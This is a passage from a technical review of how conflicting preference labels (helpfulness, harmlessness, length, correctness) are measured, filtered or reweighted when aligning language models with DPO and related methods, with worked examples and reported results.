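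Wu and colleagues also built a dataset designed to have a low conflict score. GPT-4 compared 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and named the quality that decided each comparison, which produced 37 qualities. GPT-4 then condensed these into six that were meant to compete as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Finally, it rated both responses in every pair on all six, and each pair was assigned to the quality on which the two ratings differed most. The resulting dataset, also named Hummer, has 46,000 pairs and a conflict score of 14.4. Drawing more pairs during training from the qualities on which accuracy was below average lowered the score to 11.0.

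Part of this improvement comes from leaving harmlessness out of Hummer's six qualities, which avoids the well-known conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. The measure also applies only to a dataset as a whole, so a developer can't use a score of 85 to identify which pairs to remove.

### Preference divergence

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, score each pair by how far the other objectives support its label. Each pair in their starting pool has one label for one aspect, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another, so the pool needs no more labels than usual.

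Their score comes from the same algebra as DPO. Suppose there are K aspects, each with its own reward, and the aim is to maximise the average reward. Write g for the gap in one aspect's reward between the preferred and the rejected response. At the optimum, the model's margin m on a pair equals the average of the K gaps. The gap for the aspect that the annotator judged is therefore K × m minus the sum of the other gaps. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

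loss = −log sigmoid(K × m + PD), where PD = −(sum of the other aspects' gaps).

Preference divergence (PD) is negative when the other aspects mostly support the label and positive when they mostly oppose it. This loss reweights samples by their PD. A pair with a PD of −1.3 starts with an influence on the model of 0.79 and a pair with a PD of +1.3 starts at 0.21, instead of the usual 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested this loss but prefer a simpler way to use PD. They compute it once, keep the pairs with the most negative values and train on them with ordinary DPO. No training computation then goes to pairs of little use, and errors in the estimated gaps affect only which pairs they keep.

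The true gaps are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them with small reward models. For each aspect, they train a scorer on 30% of the pairs with labels for that aspect, correcting for its tendency to favour long answers. Each scorer then scores the pairs from the other aspects. Some scorers produce larger numbers than others, so the method divides each gap by a value close to the largest gap that scorer produces, then clips the result to between −1 and 1. With four aspects, each pair gets scores from three scorers, so PD ranges from −3 to 3.

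Take an invented pair. The prompt asks, in one sentence, how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Response A says a few days at most, and adds a second sentence about cooling the rice quickly. Response B says two weeks. The annotator judged only helpfulness and preferred A. The other three scorers give these results:

| Scorer | Gap (A minus B) | Scale | Gap ÷ scale | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
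| Honesty | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instruction following | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Truthfulness | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 1.3, so PD is −1.3 and the pair has a good chance of being kept. The instruction-following scorer scores B slightly higher, because A used two sentences, but the other two scorers outweigh it. If the annotator had preferred B, every gap would change sign, PD would be +1.3, and the pair would probably be dropped.

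### Results with 30% of the data

Zhang and colleagues report explicit conflicts, where one aspect and the overall preference favour different responses, in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. This measure differs from counting disagreements between any two objectives, so the figure is not directly comparable with the conflict rates for HelpSteer and BeaverTails.

They made 63,452 pairs from UltraFeedback's ratings. For each prompt, they paired the response that had the highest average rating with another chosen at random, then labelled the pair according to one randomly chosen aspect. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval 2. The second column of figures adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, and the GPU hours include scoring.

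| Training data | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.1 | 14.0 | 0 |
| All pairs, ordinary DPO | 15.2 | 21.1 | 33.6 |
| All pairs, loss with PD | 19.4 | 24.7 | 42.1 |
| Random 30% | 14.7 | 19.6 | 10.1 |
| 30% chosen by one general reward model | 19.6 | 23.3 | 16.2 |
| 30% chosen by PD | 21.0 | 26.1 | 18.6 |

Selection by PD beat training on all the data and took 45% less computing time. The saving was smaller on HelpSteer, where Zhang and colleagues kept half the pairs. Computing time there fell from 10.0 hours to 8.7, and the win rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%.

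The random sample did almost as well as the full dataset, so the other 70% of the pairs added little. The general reward model is trained on all the labels together, without separating aspects. Keeping the pairs whose labels best match its scores raised the win rate by 4.9 points over random selection. Using the aspects added another 1.4 points, or 2.8 on the length-controlled measure. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, likewise improved both reward models and DPO by keeping pairs with large, consistent reward gaps. Much of the benefit of PD therefore probably comes from removing doubtful labels, which doesn't require several objectives.

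The UltraFeedback scores in the table match those for a version of the dataset in which 10% of the pairs conflict. When Zhang and colleagues raised this to 30%, the length-controlled win rate for ordinary DPO on all pairs fell from 21.1% to 16.4%, while the rate for selection by PD fell only from 26.1% to 24.7%. Selection by the general reward model also held up fairly well, at 21.8%, so PD's lead over it hardly changed, although the aspects might be expected to matter more in data with more conflicts.

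The method also worked on a commercial task, writing sales scripts for Taobao's live-streamed shopping. A model trained on all 30,000 pairs scored 1.33, on a scale where 1 means equal to the starting model. Training on only the best 30% of pairs by PD gave 1.43, and training on the best 50% gave 1.53.

### Keeping only unanimous pairs

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, use a stricter rule. A pair passes only if the preferred response has the higher reward on every objective. The rice pair would fail because the other response scores slightly higher on instruction following. Preference divergence can accept a pair in which the preferred response scores lower on one objective, if its advantage on the others is large enough.

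The justification is that both objectives' labels affect the gradient through the same DPO margin, so if the labels favour the same response, training for one objective cannot work against the other on that pair. This argument doesn't cover other prompts, where the same parameter update could still do damage.

In the published version of the work, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), Xu and colleagues report that 60% of pairs in HelpSteer2 fail the consistency test for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then took a model trained for harmlessness and trained it further for helpfulness on UltraFeedback. With all the pairs, its rate of harmless answers fell from 90.4% to 56.5%, while its helpfulness win rate rose from 35.9% to 72.3%. With only the consistent pairs, harmlessness stayed at 91.0%, but helpfulness rose to 43.4%, about a fifth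 of the gain with all the pairs.

Xu and colleagues therefore generate new candidates as well as filtering. For each prompt, the model adds eight responses to the original two, making 45 possible pairs. Reward models for each objective score all ten responses, and the method discards every pair where the reward models disagree about which response is better. From the rest, it keeps the pair with the largest score gap on the objective currently in training. In the same experiment, this gave 84.4% for harmlessness and 71.1% for helpfulness, almost the full gain in helpfulness with a much smaller loss of harmlessness.

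A baseline in the same experiment makes it less likely that new responses alone, without the consistency rule, explain this improvement. The baseline also sampled several responses per prompt, but it paired the one with the highest average reward with the one with the lowest. It did worse on both harmlessness (74.6%) and helpfulness (66.9%).

Unanimity becomes much harder to find as objectives are added. If each objective's preference were an independent coin toss, two objectives would agree on the better of two responses half the time, four objectives one time in eight, and fifteen objectives one time in 16,384. *STAGE* (2026) tried a version of the rule with fifteen objectives, 20,000 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. Independent coin tosses would leave about 150 usable prompts. Real objectives overlap, so the rule kept more than that, but still fewer than 2,000 training examples. Xu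 and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule, either by requiring agreement only between the objectives most likely to clash or by allowing 5% to 10% of inconsistent pairs.

### Agreement as a sign of quality

Both methods assume that a pair is better training material when its scores agree. This clearly holds at the extremes. On the dataset with the most conflicts, Zhang and colleagues reversed their rule and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest PD. The resulting model scored 0.47 in head-to-head comparisons, where 1 means equal to a model trained on all the overall labels. The starting model scored 0.64, so training on these pairs made it worse.

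The evidence is weaker away from the extremes. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping pairs from the middle of the ranking in the dataset with 10% conflicts. At a budget of 40%, the middle selection scored 1.22, the most agreed-on pairs 1.23, and a random selection 1.08, even though the first two selections can share only about a quarter of their pairs. Avoiding the worst pairs seems to matter more than finding the most agreed-on ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the judge in these comparisons favours long answers, and that their selection keeps its lead on the length-controlled measure.

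Agreement also reflects the gap between two responses, and a large gap can separate a mediocre answer from a terrible one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the preferred and rejected responses separately. Better preferred responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They argue that a large contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with a better preferred response. Zhang and colleagues' experiment cannot rule out this explanation. One response in each of their pairs had the highest average rating for its prompt, so a label that the other aspects support usually favours that response. Selecting for agreement therefore also selects for good preferred responses. A developer could test this explanation by comparing pairs with equally good preferred responses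 but different levels of agreement.

The scorers are another weak point because they are trained on the labels they are meant to check. Preference divergence partly protects against this, since the honesty scorer only scores pairs labelled for other aspects, never the honesty pairs it was trained on. But GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings for all the aspects. If it rates confident answers too highly for both honesty and truthfulness, the two scorers will learn the same error and agree with each other. Zhang and colleagues also use a single model with 3 billion parameters for all the aspects, with instructions that specify which one to score. Agreement between four scores from one model is weaker evidence than agreement between four separately trained models.

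Zhang and colleagues checked the scorers against the dataset's ratings and found generally low rates of disagreement. This shows that the scorers reproduce the ratings, but the ratings themselves could still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also computed PD directly from the ratings, without any scorers, and got a length-controlled win rate of 25.4%. This is close to the 26.1% in the table, so estimation errors had little effect on the win rate for this dataset.

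They could do more harm on a pool that combines separate collections. Zhang and colleagues assigned aspects to pairs at random, so every scorer trained on the same kinds of prompts that it later scored. For example, a helpfulness scorer trained on the ordinary requests in Anthropic's data would have to score the attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which are unlike its training prompts. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team with the same leading surnames, found that strong reward models perform poorly in such conditions. Scoring several attributes helped in some tests, but labels for those attributes are scarce. When the team used reward scores to pick the best of many responses, adding a weak multi-attribute model gave worse results than using an ordinary reward model alone.

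The sum in PD weights a poor scorer as heavily as a good one. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues found that among separate safety rules, those with the most widely spread ratings tended to be the least accurate at picking the response people preferred. Dividing each scorer's gaps by its own scale makes the gaps comparable, but doesn't show which scorers are more reliable.

### The conditions behind the theorem

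Zhang and colleagues support their rule with a theorem about a developer who trains with ordinary DPO on a chosen fraction of the pairs, then measures the loss with PD on the whole pool. The theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on that loss and proves that keeping the pairs with the most negative PD values minimizes both bounds. Another selection could still give a lower loss, because minimizing the bounds doesn't necessarily minimize the loss itself.

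The proof also needs the trained model to treat kept and discarded pairs differently enough. If every reward lies between 0 and r, the condition is

2(K − 1)/K × r ≤ c₂ − c₀,

where c₂ is an upper limit on the margin for kept pairs and c₀ an upper limit on the average margin for discarded ones. With four aspects and r = 1, the limits must differ by at least 1.5. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.5 means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of about 3.3 million. Over a response of 300 words this is only about 5% per word, so Zhang and colleagues' description of the condition as mild is reasonable.

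The proof for the upper bound also requires a positive margin on every kept pair, which is harder to satisfy. One pass of DPO over tens of thousands of pairs will probably leave some without a positive margin. The bounds also assume that the limits on the margins stay the same whichever pairs the developer keeps. In practice, training on a different selection produces a different model, with different margins on the pairs left out. The theorem makes the rule plausible, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

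In defining a conflict, Zhang and colleagues make their most important assumption, that the aspects are compatible and conflicts come mainly from poor data. This is reasonable for honesty and truthfulness but not for the request about igniting pyrogen, where helpfulness and harmlessness favour different answers. In a pool with three aspects related to helpfulness and one for harmlessness, a correct harmlessness label that favours withholding the calculation could face three opposing scorers and get a PD of +3, the worst possible score. Splitting helpfulness into more aspects would give it more votes. Zhang and colleagues suggest unequal weights, or a focus on the worst-served aspect, as future work.

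AlpacaEval and the head-to-head comparisons would not reveal such a loss, because they measure general quality, not harmlessness. Vu and colleagues measured each objective's reward separately and found that excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine of their settings.

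## Discarding or down-weighting conflicting pairs

The result from Vu and colleagues on excluding conflicting pairs seems to contradict the gains from preference divergence and reward consistency. Part of the disagreement comes from failing to separate conflicts caused by annotator mistakes from conflicts where helpfulness and harmlessness favour different answers.

### Raising the share of conflicts

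*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* provides the most direct evidence against conflicting pairs. The team trained models on equal-sized subsets of preference data in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. They used correctness and verbosity labels from HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails. They compared two training methods, DPO soups and MODPO. DPO soups trains a specialist model for each objective and averages the specialists' parameters. MODPO, the main method in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, trains a reward model for one objective and builds its scores into the DPO loss for the other. The team varied the weights on the two objectives and scored the answers with existing reward models to get a Pareto front for each subset.

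The front fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose, on both datasets and with both methods. With DPO soups and 90% conflicts, it came close to the scores of the model before any preference training. Helpfulness and harmlessness declined more than correctness and verbosity. A stronger starting model scored higher on BeaverTails but showed the same decline. The HelpSteer evidence is weaker because the training set had only 970 pairs, so equal-sized subsets with 0% and 90% conflicts can have contained at most about 510 pairs each.

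The arithmetic of DPO loss weighting shows why conflicts waste training. Suppose helpfulness favours response A and has weight w, while harmlessness favours B and has weight 1 − w. With m as the margin in favour of A, the loss on the pair is

−w × log sigmoid(m) − (1 − w) × log sigmoid(−m).

The weighted loss is lowest when sigmoid(m) = w, where m is the model's margin for response A over response B and w is the weight on the objective that favours A. At w = 0.5 the best margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the pair, which takes the place of one it could learn from. At w = 0.8 the best margin is 1.39, and at w = 0.2 it is −1.39. If both objectives favour A, their losses are identical and w has no effect.

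The same arithmetic helps explain why the trade-off became harder to steer in the experiment. With fewer conflicts, changing the weights on the objectives changed the models less. The team suspects that this is because filtering makes the data less varied. A simpler explanation is that the weights matter only on conflicting pairs. With no conflicts, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels are the same, so DPO soups trains both specialists on identical data, and averaging them in different proportions changes very little.

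Filtering also removes comparisons between responses on the Pareto front. The objectives always conflict on these pairs, unless the responses tie, because a response that was better on both objectives would displace the other. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of filtering on an artificial problem where prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Leaving out terms that depend only on the prompt, the first objective scores a response y as √y − y, which is highest at 0.25, and the second scores it as −y², which is highest at 0. Every response from 0 to 0.25 is on the front, where the first objective scores larger numbers higher and the second scores smaller numbers higher. Above 0.25, both score smaller numbers higher. Apart from random errors in the labels, pairs on which the objectives agree can teach a model to come down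 to 0.25 but not how much further to go.

DPO on only the pairs on which the objectives agreed missed large parts of the Pareto front. DPO on labels from a weighted sum of the objectives also missed large parts, so keeping the conflicting pairs was not enough. Maximising one objective while holding the other above a chosen minimum came close to the front.

*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* rejects simply discarding conflicting pairs, since they make up over half of BeaverTails. Instead, it adds a third response that is meant to beat both originals on both objectives, then trains the model to prefer it to each of them. The model writes and revises the candidates itself, and the specialists' scores determine which ones are kept. This produced 2,102 new responses from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs, and training on them improved the Pareto front. The same procedure brought no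 improvement on pairs without conflicts. The filter was imperfect, though. Outside reward models scored the new BeaverTails responses as safer than the originals but, on average, 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful original.

### Buying one label at a time

Labeling preference data costs more as the number of objectives grows. To address this, Vu and colleagues propose OGC-DPO, which treats each combination of a response pair and an objective as a separate question for the annotator. An annotator can therefore label a pair for harmlessness without also labeling it for helpfulness.

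Training takes six rounds. In each round, the model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which makes 3,000 pairs. With five objectives there are 15,000 possible questions, and the budget covers 300, or 1,800 over the whole run. The method picks the first 300 at random. From then on it picks the questions with the highest

score = |q − p| × novelty.

Here q = sigmoid(m) is the probability that A wins given the model's current margin m, and p is the predicted probability that an annotator judging this objective would choose A. Each objective has a small predictor, trained on the labels bought so far, that supplies p. The difference between q and p also determines how strongly the label should change the model. Novelty starts at 1 and measures how far the direction of that change differs from the changes produced by earlier labels for the same objective. After the method buys a label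 with a difference of 0.6, the score of an otherwise identical question for the same objective drops from 0.60 to 0.51. The pair's scores for the other objectives stay the same.

The formula favours conflicting pairs, although it has no explicit term for conflict. Suppose p is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. If the model's q is 0.5, the differences are 0.4 and 0.3. If training raises q to 0.9, the difference for helpfulness disappears, but the one for harmlessness grows to 0.7. Whatever q is, at least one difference is 0.35 or more, because the model cannot match both predictions. If both predictions were 0.9, the model could match them, and the pair would then provide no further training signal. Vu and colleagues therefore argue that filtering out conflicting pairs removes exactly the pairs that always carry some signal. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO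 chose on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% on UltraFeedback and 58–80% on HelpSteer.

The argument proves that a label on such a pair will change the model, but not that the change will improve the model. Labels for two objectives could move the margin back and forth. The case for keeping conflicting pairs therefore depends on the experiment. Vu and colleagues reran OGC-DPO without conflicting pairs for three models on three datasets, using the same budget on other pairs. The average reward fell in all nine settings. The drop was largest for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF and small on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

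Reward models labelled all of these pairs in place of human annotators and also scored the finished models, so a model that learned their quirks would score higher for it. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the simulated labels were also nearly random. The simulated annotator chose A with probability sigmoid(A's score − B's score), and most scores on these datasets lie between 0 and 1. In one HelpSteer pair that Vu and colleagues present as informative, the helpfulness scores differ by 0.0195, so the annotator would pick the higher-scoring response only 50.5% of the time. This may be why excluding conflicts mattered so little on these two datasets. The labels are much more reliable on PKU-SafeRLHF, where score gaps can exceed ten points.

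Filtering out conflicting pairs can remove useful training data. In one of their examples, a user asks how to make a phishing website more sophisticated. One response declines but offers to explain how to collect user data legally, and the other only refuses. The first scores 16.9 points higher for helpfulness and 6.2 points lower for harmlessness, so the pair conflicts. Discarding it gives the model one fewer chance to learn that a refusal can include a useful alternative. Other conflicting pairs teach almost nothing. Two refusals to give a senator's home address ended with the same sentence, yet one scored 0.25 points higher for helpfulness and the other 2.69 points higher for harmlessness. A filter that considers only which response scores higher on each objective would discard both pairs. Considering the size of the gaps as well would distinguish them.

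A filter that judges responses one at a time can also discard useful comparisons between them. In one form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a filter discards any response that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. *GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this filter on models learning to use software tools. Between 23% and 27% of the discarded responses matched the correct answer exactly. Suppose the group averages 2 for correctness and 0.5 for length. A response scoring 3 and 0.4 fails the filter, yet it is better on both counts than one scoring 1 and 0.3. About 87% of the discarded responses had at least one comparison in which both rewards favored the same response.

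Also training on these comparisons raised the smaller model's accuracy from 62.5% to 65.0% with two rewards. The other three combinations of model and rewards gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points. These gains are modest and come from single training runs, and the largest amounts to 15 test questions. Xu and colleagues also tried ranking the responses by total reward, so that a gain on one reward could make up for a loss on the other. Accuracy then fell to 61.8%, below the filter's. In this case, recovering discarded responses helped only when the pairs used did not conflict.

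### Lowering the weight of conflicts

In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) propose a way to calculate how much weight to give conflicting pairs. In their setting, each pair has a preference label and each response has a separate score, such as its length or whether its answer is correct. A pair conflicts if the preferred response does worse on that score. All other pairs, including ties, are matching pairs.

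One of Liu and Yan's cases is HelpSteer2, where the label shows which response is more helpful and the developer also wants short answers. The preferred response is the longer one in 57% of the 7,220 pairs, so ordinary DPO on them makes long responses more probable. Liu and Yan call this constraint drift, a rise during training in the expected amount of whatever the second criterion penalizes, which here is length. They measure it on the recorded pairs. For example, if the two responses have 1,000 and 1,500 characters and the model gives the longer one 40% of their combined probability, the expected length is 1,200 characters. If training raises that share to 50%, the expected length rises to 1,250, a drift of 50 characters.

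Each conflicting pair adds to the drift by moving probability towards the longer response, an effect that Liu and Yan call pressure. A matching pair moves probability towards the shorter response, which they call repair. At the start of training, DPO applies the same factor of 0.5 to every pair, so the factor cancels when one divides repair by pressure. If one also assumes that a character of difference matters equally in both kinds of pair, what remains is

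ratio = (share of matching pairs × their average gap) / (share of conflicting pairs × their average gap).

Ordinary DPO should be safe when the ratio of repair to pressure is at least 1. HelpSteer2 has a ratio of 0.71. If the preferred response is on average 100 characters longer in the conflicting pairs, it is about 94 characters shorter in the matching ones. In every hundred pairs, the 57 conflicting ones then produce a pressure of 57 × 100 = 5,700, and the 43 matching ones produce a repair of 43 × 94, or about 4,040.

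Their method, CoDPO, lowers the weight of conflicting pairs until the average weight equals the ratio. Matching pairs keep a weight of 1. A conflicting pair gets

weight = e^(−(d/τ)^8),

where d is how much worse the preferred response scores on the second criterion. Before training, a simple search finds the value of τ that gives the right average. Because of the eighth power, the weight drops abruptly. It is 0.996 when d is half of τ, 0.37 when d equals τ, and practically zero when d is one and a half times τ. An average of 0.71 on HelpSteer2 therefore means keeping most conflicting pairs almost untouched and nearly discarding those in which the preferred response is much longer. When the criterion is correctness, every conflicting pair has the same gap, so they all get the same weight.

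The ratio describes only the start of training, so CoDPO also adds an amount proportional to the cost gap to each pair's margin during training. This makes DPO treat conflicting pairs as if the model had already learned more of them, and matching pairs as if it had learned less. Every 500 steps, the method checks the expected cost on the training pairs and strengthens the adjustment if the cost has risen.

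### What full filtering gives up

To test the balance between pressure and repair, Liu and Yan trained models with different average weights on the conflicting pairs. A weight of 0 discards these pairs, and a weight of 1 is ordinary DPO. The table shows results for HelpSteer2 and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For GSM8K, the preference was for more detailed explanations, and the second criterion was a correct answer. The probabilities of the preferred response are averages over the training pairs.

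| Average weight of conflicting pairs | HelpSteer2: drift (characters) | HelpSteer2: probability of preferred response | GSM8K: drift in wrong answers (points) | GSM8K: probability of preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45.4% | – | 35.1% |
| 0 | −46 | 48.9% | −13.8 | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | −30 | 53.2% | +1.6 | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | −15 | 55.0% | +2.9 | 43.4% |
| 0.7 | −5 | 56.0% | +4.1 | 44.3% |
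| 1 | +20 | 56.6% | +5.9 | 45.3% |

On HelpSteer2, full filtering kept 31% of the preference gain from ordinary DPO, while a weight of 0.7 kept 95% and still reduced the expected length slightly. Across HelpSteer2, GSM8K and two other question-answering sets, full filtering kept between 7% and 41% of the gain. On TL;DR, a set of summaries with human preferences, full filtering made the model less likely to favour the preferred summary than it was before training.

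These percentages exaggerate the loss, because Liu and Yan measured the gain on the training pairs, including the conflicting ones. The ordinary DPO model was trained on all of those pairs, whereas the filtered HelpSteer2 model was trained on only 43% of them. On GSM8K, the gain is undesirable, because the preferred response has a wrong answer in 71% of the pairs, so a model that learns the preference learns to favour detailed mistakes. Full filtering kept only 7% of that gain but cut the probability of a wrong answer from 36.3% to 22.5%, which makes it the better choice for a developer who wants correct arithmetic.

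The ratio correctly predicted whether ordinary DPO would cause drift in all six of Liu and Yan's datasets. It predicted the right weight less accurately. On HelpSteer2, drift changed sign at a weight of about 0.76, close to the ratio of 0.71. In the four other datasets with drift, the ratio was too high. It was too high by the most on a second set of mathematics pairs, where it was 0.80 and the sign changed at about 0.50. Setting the weight by the ratio would therefore still leave some drift there.

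PKU-SafeRLHF was the exception, with almost no drift, and Liu and Yan count only 2.5% of its pairs as conflicting. The BeaverTails subset with 53.83% conflicts is named PKU-SafeRLHF-10K in its public release, so the two figures describe closely related data. The 53.83% comes from comparing helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, while the 2.5% comes from comparing helpfulness labels with a safety score and counting ties as agreement. Conflict rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each paper defines a conflict.

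Liu and Yan's results for ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 are hard to reconcile. It caused a drift of 20 characters in their experiment on conflict weights, shown in the table above, and 59 in their comparison with other methods, although the probability of the preferred response was 56.6% in both. In that comparison, CoDPO's weights alone reduced the drift from 59 characters to 20, and adding the margin adjustment reduced it to 18.7. On GSM8K, the complete method still made wrong answers 8.2 points more probable, compared with 12.9 for ordinary DPO.

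In the comparison, CoDPO also raised the probability of the preferred response on HelpSteer2 to 64.0%, well above ordinary DPO, whereas no weight in the other experiment produced a probability above 56.6%. Only the comparison therefore supports the claim that CoDPO improves preference learning. An AI judge found little difference between the written answers, preferring CoDPO's in 14.1% of cases and ordinary DPO's in 10.5%, and calling the rest ties.

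### Labelling errors and true trade-offs

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides annotator disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from mistakes and unclear instructions, which developers can fix. Signal arises when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. The same distinction applies when the labels for two objectives disagree.

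Labeling errors can create many false conflicts. Suppose the label for each of two objectives is wrong 10% of the time, independently. Even if the objectives never disagreed, 18% of pairs would look conflicting. If they really disagreed on 20% of pairs, 31% would look conflicting, and nearly half of those conflicts would be false. If they disagreed on half the pairs, only 18% of the apparent conflicts would be false. Discarding conflicting pairs therefore makes more sense when the objectives rarely disagree.

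Removing labels that are probably wrong works. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, reports that removing unreliable labels is better than reversing them, and that a smaller clean dataset can work better than a larger noisy one. But nobody knows the true labels, so the benchmark cannot show how many of the removed labels were wrong.

Annotators often disagree for reasons other than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. A manual review of such examples in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators differed over formatting, personal taste and which of two refusals was better.

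One person's judgements can conflict too. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians chose between pairs of answers and rated both for safety. Depending on the safety criterion, clinicians rated the answer they chose no safer than the one they rejected in 39% to 46% of 5,168 comparisons. Some of these pairs tied on safety, but treating all of them as mistakes would be hard to justify.

This distinction may explain part of the gap between the experiments on BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Scoring does not explain it, because both teams scored helpfulness and harmlessness with the same two reward models. The BeaverTails labels came from people and include their mistakes, whereas Vu and colleagues took their labels from the reward models that later scored the results. The training also differed. In the BeaverTails experiment, every conflicting pair had both labels, and averaging two specialists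 tends to cancel what they learned from these pairs. OGC-DPO could obtain just one of the two labels, and it used a method designed for conflicts to combine the objectives' gradients. Neither team tried the other's training method, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

A developer can estimate the share of errors by asking fresh annotators to relabel a few hundred conflicting pairs, although this won't reveal mistakes that all annotators make. If most of the conflicts disappear, filtering makes sense. If they remain, the right treatment depends on the model's purpose. When one objective should always take priority, as correctness should over detail in mathematics, the developer can drop the conflicting pairs or keep only that objective's labels. A model that has to support several balances needs the conflicting pairs, because different balances can rank them differently. If the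 model needs only a single compromise, such as helpful answers that aren't too long, the developer can down-weight the conflicting pairs, which keeps most of the preference signal, or add a new response that is better on both objectives, which can remove the conflict.

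## What weights on data cannot achieve

Reweighting a conflicting pair changes how strongly it affects the model, but not which responses it compares or how much information its labels contain. Some outcomes are therefore impossible under any weights, and others are possible only under certain conditions.

### Opposite labels on one pair

When helpfulness favours response A with weight w and harmlessness favours B with weight 1 − w, the weighted DPO loss is lowest where sigmoid(m) = w, so the best margin in favour of A is

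m = log(w / (1 − w)).

At w = 0.7, the best margin is 0.85. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's becomes about 4,800 times its value in the reference model, so a moderate difference in weights can determine which of the two the model generates.

At equal weights, the model learns no preference from a conflicting pair, but the pair still counteracts preferences learned from other pairs. The slope of its loss with respect to the margin m is sigmoid(m) − w. If training on similar pairs has raised the margin to 2, a conflicting pair with equal weights pushes it back down with a strength of 0.38. A pair with a single label in favour of A pushes it up with a strength of only 0.12, so at this margin it takes about three such pairs to cancel one conflicting pair.

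A developer who weights two objectives equally has chosen indifference when they conflict, but the weights can vary by prompt. Harmlessness could get 0.9 on questions about explosives and 0.1 on questions about algebra. This works if someone can tell which prompts need which weights. It doesn't help when the right choice depends on how much better each response is, because a label records only which response won. With the same weights, a pair in which A is far more helpful and slightly less safe gets the same margin as one in which A is slightly more helpful and far less safe.

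### Weights on losses and weights on values

A developer who sets helpfulness to 40% and harmlessness to 60% probably wants the model to value each response at 0.4 times its helpfulness reward plus 0.6 times its harmlessness reward. Weighting the losses can give the opposite result. Suppose response A leads B by 6 points on helpfulness and trails by 2 on harmlessness. The weighted average of the gaps is

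0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−2) = +1.2,

so the model should favour A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators who judge helpfulness choose A 99.8% of the time, and annotators who judge harmlessness choose it 11.9% of the time. Pooling their labels with the same weights gives

0.4 × 99.8% + 0.6 × 11.9% = 47%.

The best margin is now −0.12, and the model favours B.

The order reverses because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If A's lead on helpfulness grew from 6 points to 60, the weighted average would rise from 1.2 to 22.8, but the pooled preference would still round to 47%. The two calculations nearly agree when the gaps are small. Dividing both gaps by ten gives a weighted average of 0.12 and a pooled preference of 53%, for which the best-fitting margin is 0.11. Reversals are therefore a risk mainly when annotators are nearly unanimous on one objective, as they might be when one response gives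 dangerous instructions and the other refuses.

A developer can avoid the problem by weighting the rewards themselves. This is what Zhou and colleagues do in MODPO. If w is the weight on the labelled objective and g is the gap in the reward model's scores for the other objective, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid( [m − (1 − w) × g] / w ).

In the example, w is 0.4 and g is −2. Matching the helpfulness labels requires (m + 1.2)/0.4 to equal 6, so m must be 1.2, which is the weighted average.

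Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with DPO loss weighting on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs, using two existing reward models to simulate the annotators. MODPO consistently gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness at both values of β they tried. They attribute part of the advantage to learning one objective at a time, whereas loss weighting learns both at once from noisy labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding reversals. Each MODPO model took 4.0 hours of GPU time, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the same weighted rewards.

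Weighting rewards also requires good estimates of the reward gaps between responses, and large gaps are hard to estimate from comparisons. Annotators would choose the worse response about once in 400 comparisons if the gap were 6, and once in 3,000 if it were 8. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the reward model has to infer the size of the gap from other pairs. Under the MODPO loss, the margin settles at 1.2 only if the labels include the rare choices of B. If the only label favours A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does in DPO.

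### Weights in a model that can fit every pair

When no labels contradict each other and the model can fit them all, training with any positive weights leads towards the same result, a large margin on every pair. The weights change only how quickly the model learns each pair.

Take two pairs whose margins the model can change independently, with a weight of 9 on the harmlessness pair and 1 on the helpfulness pair. If training takes small gradient steps from a margin of zero, each margin after time t satisfies

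m + e^m = 1 + weight × t.

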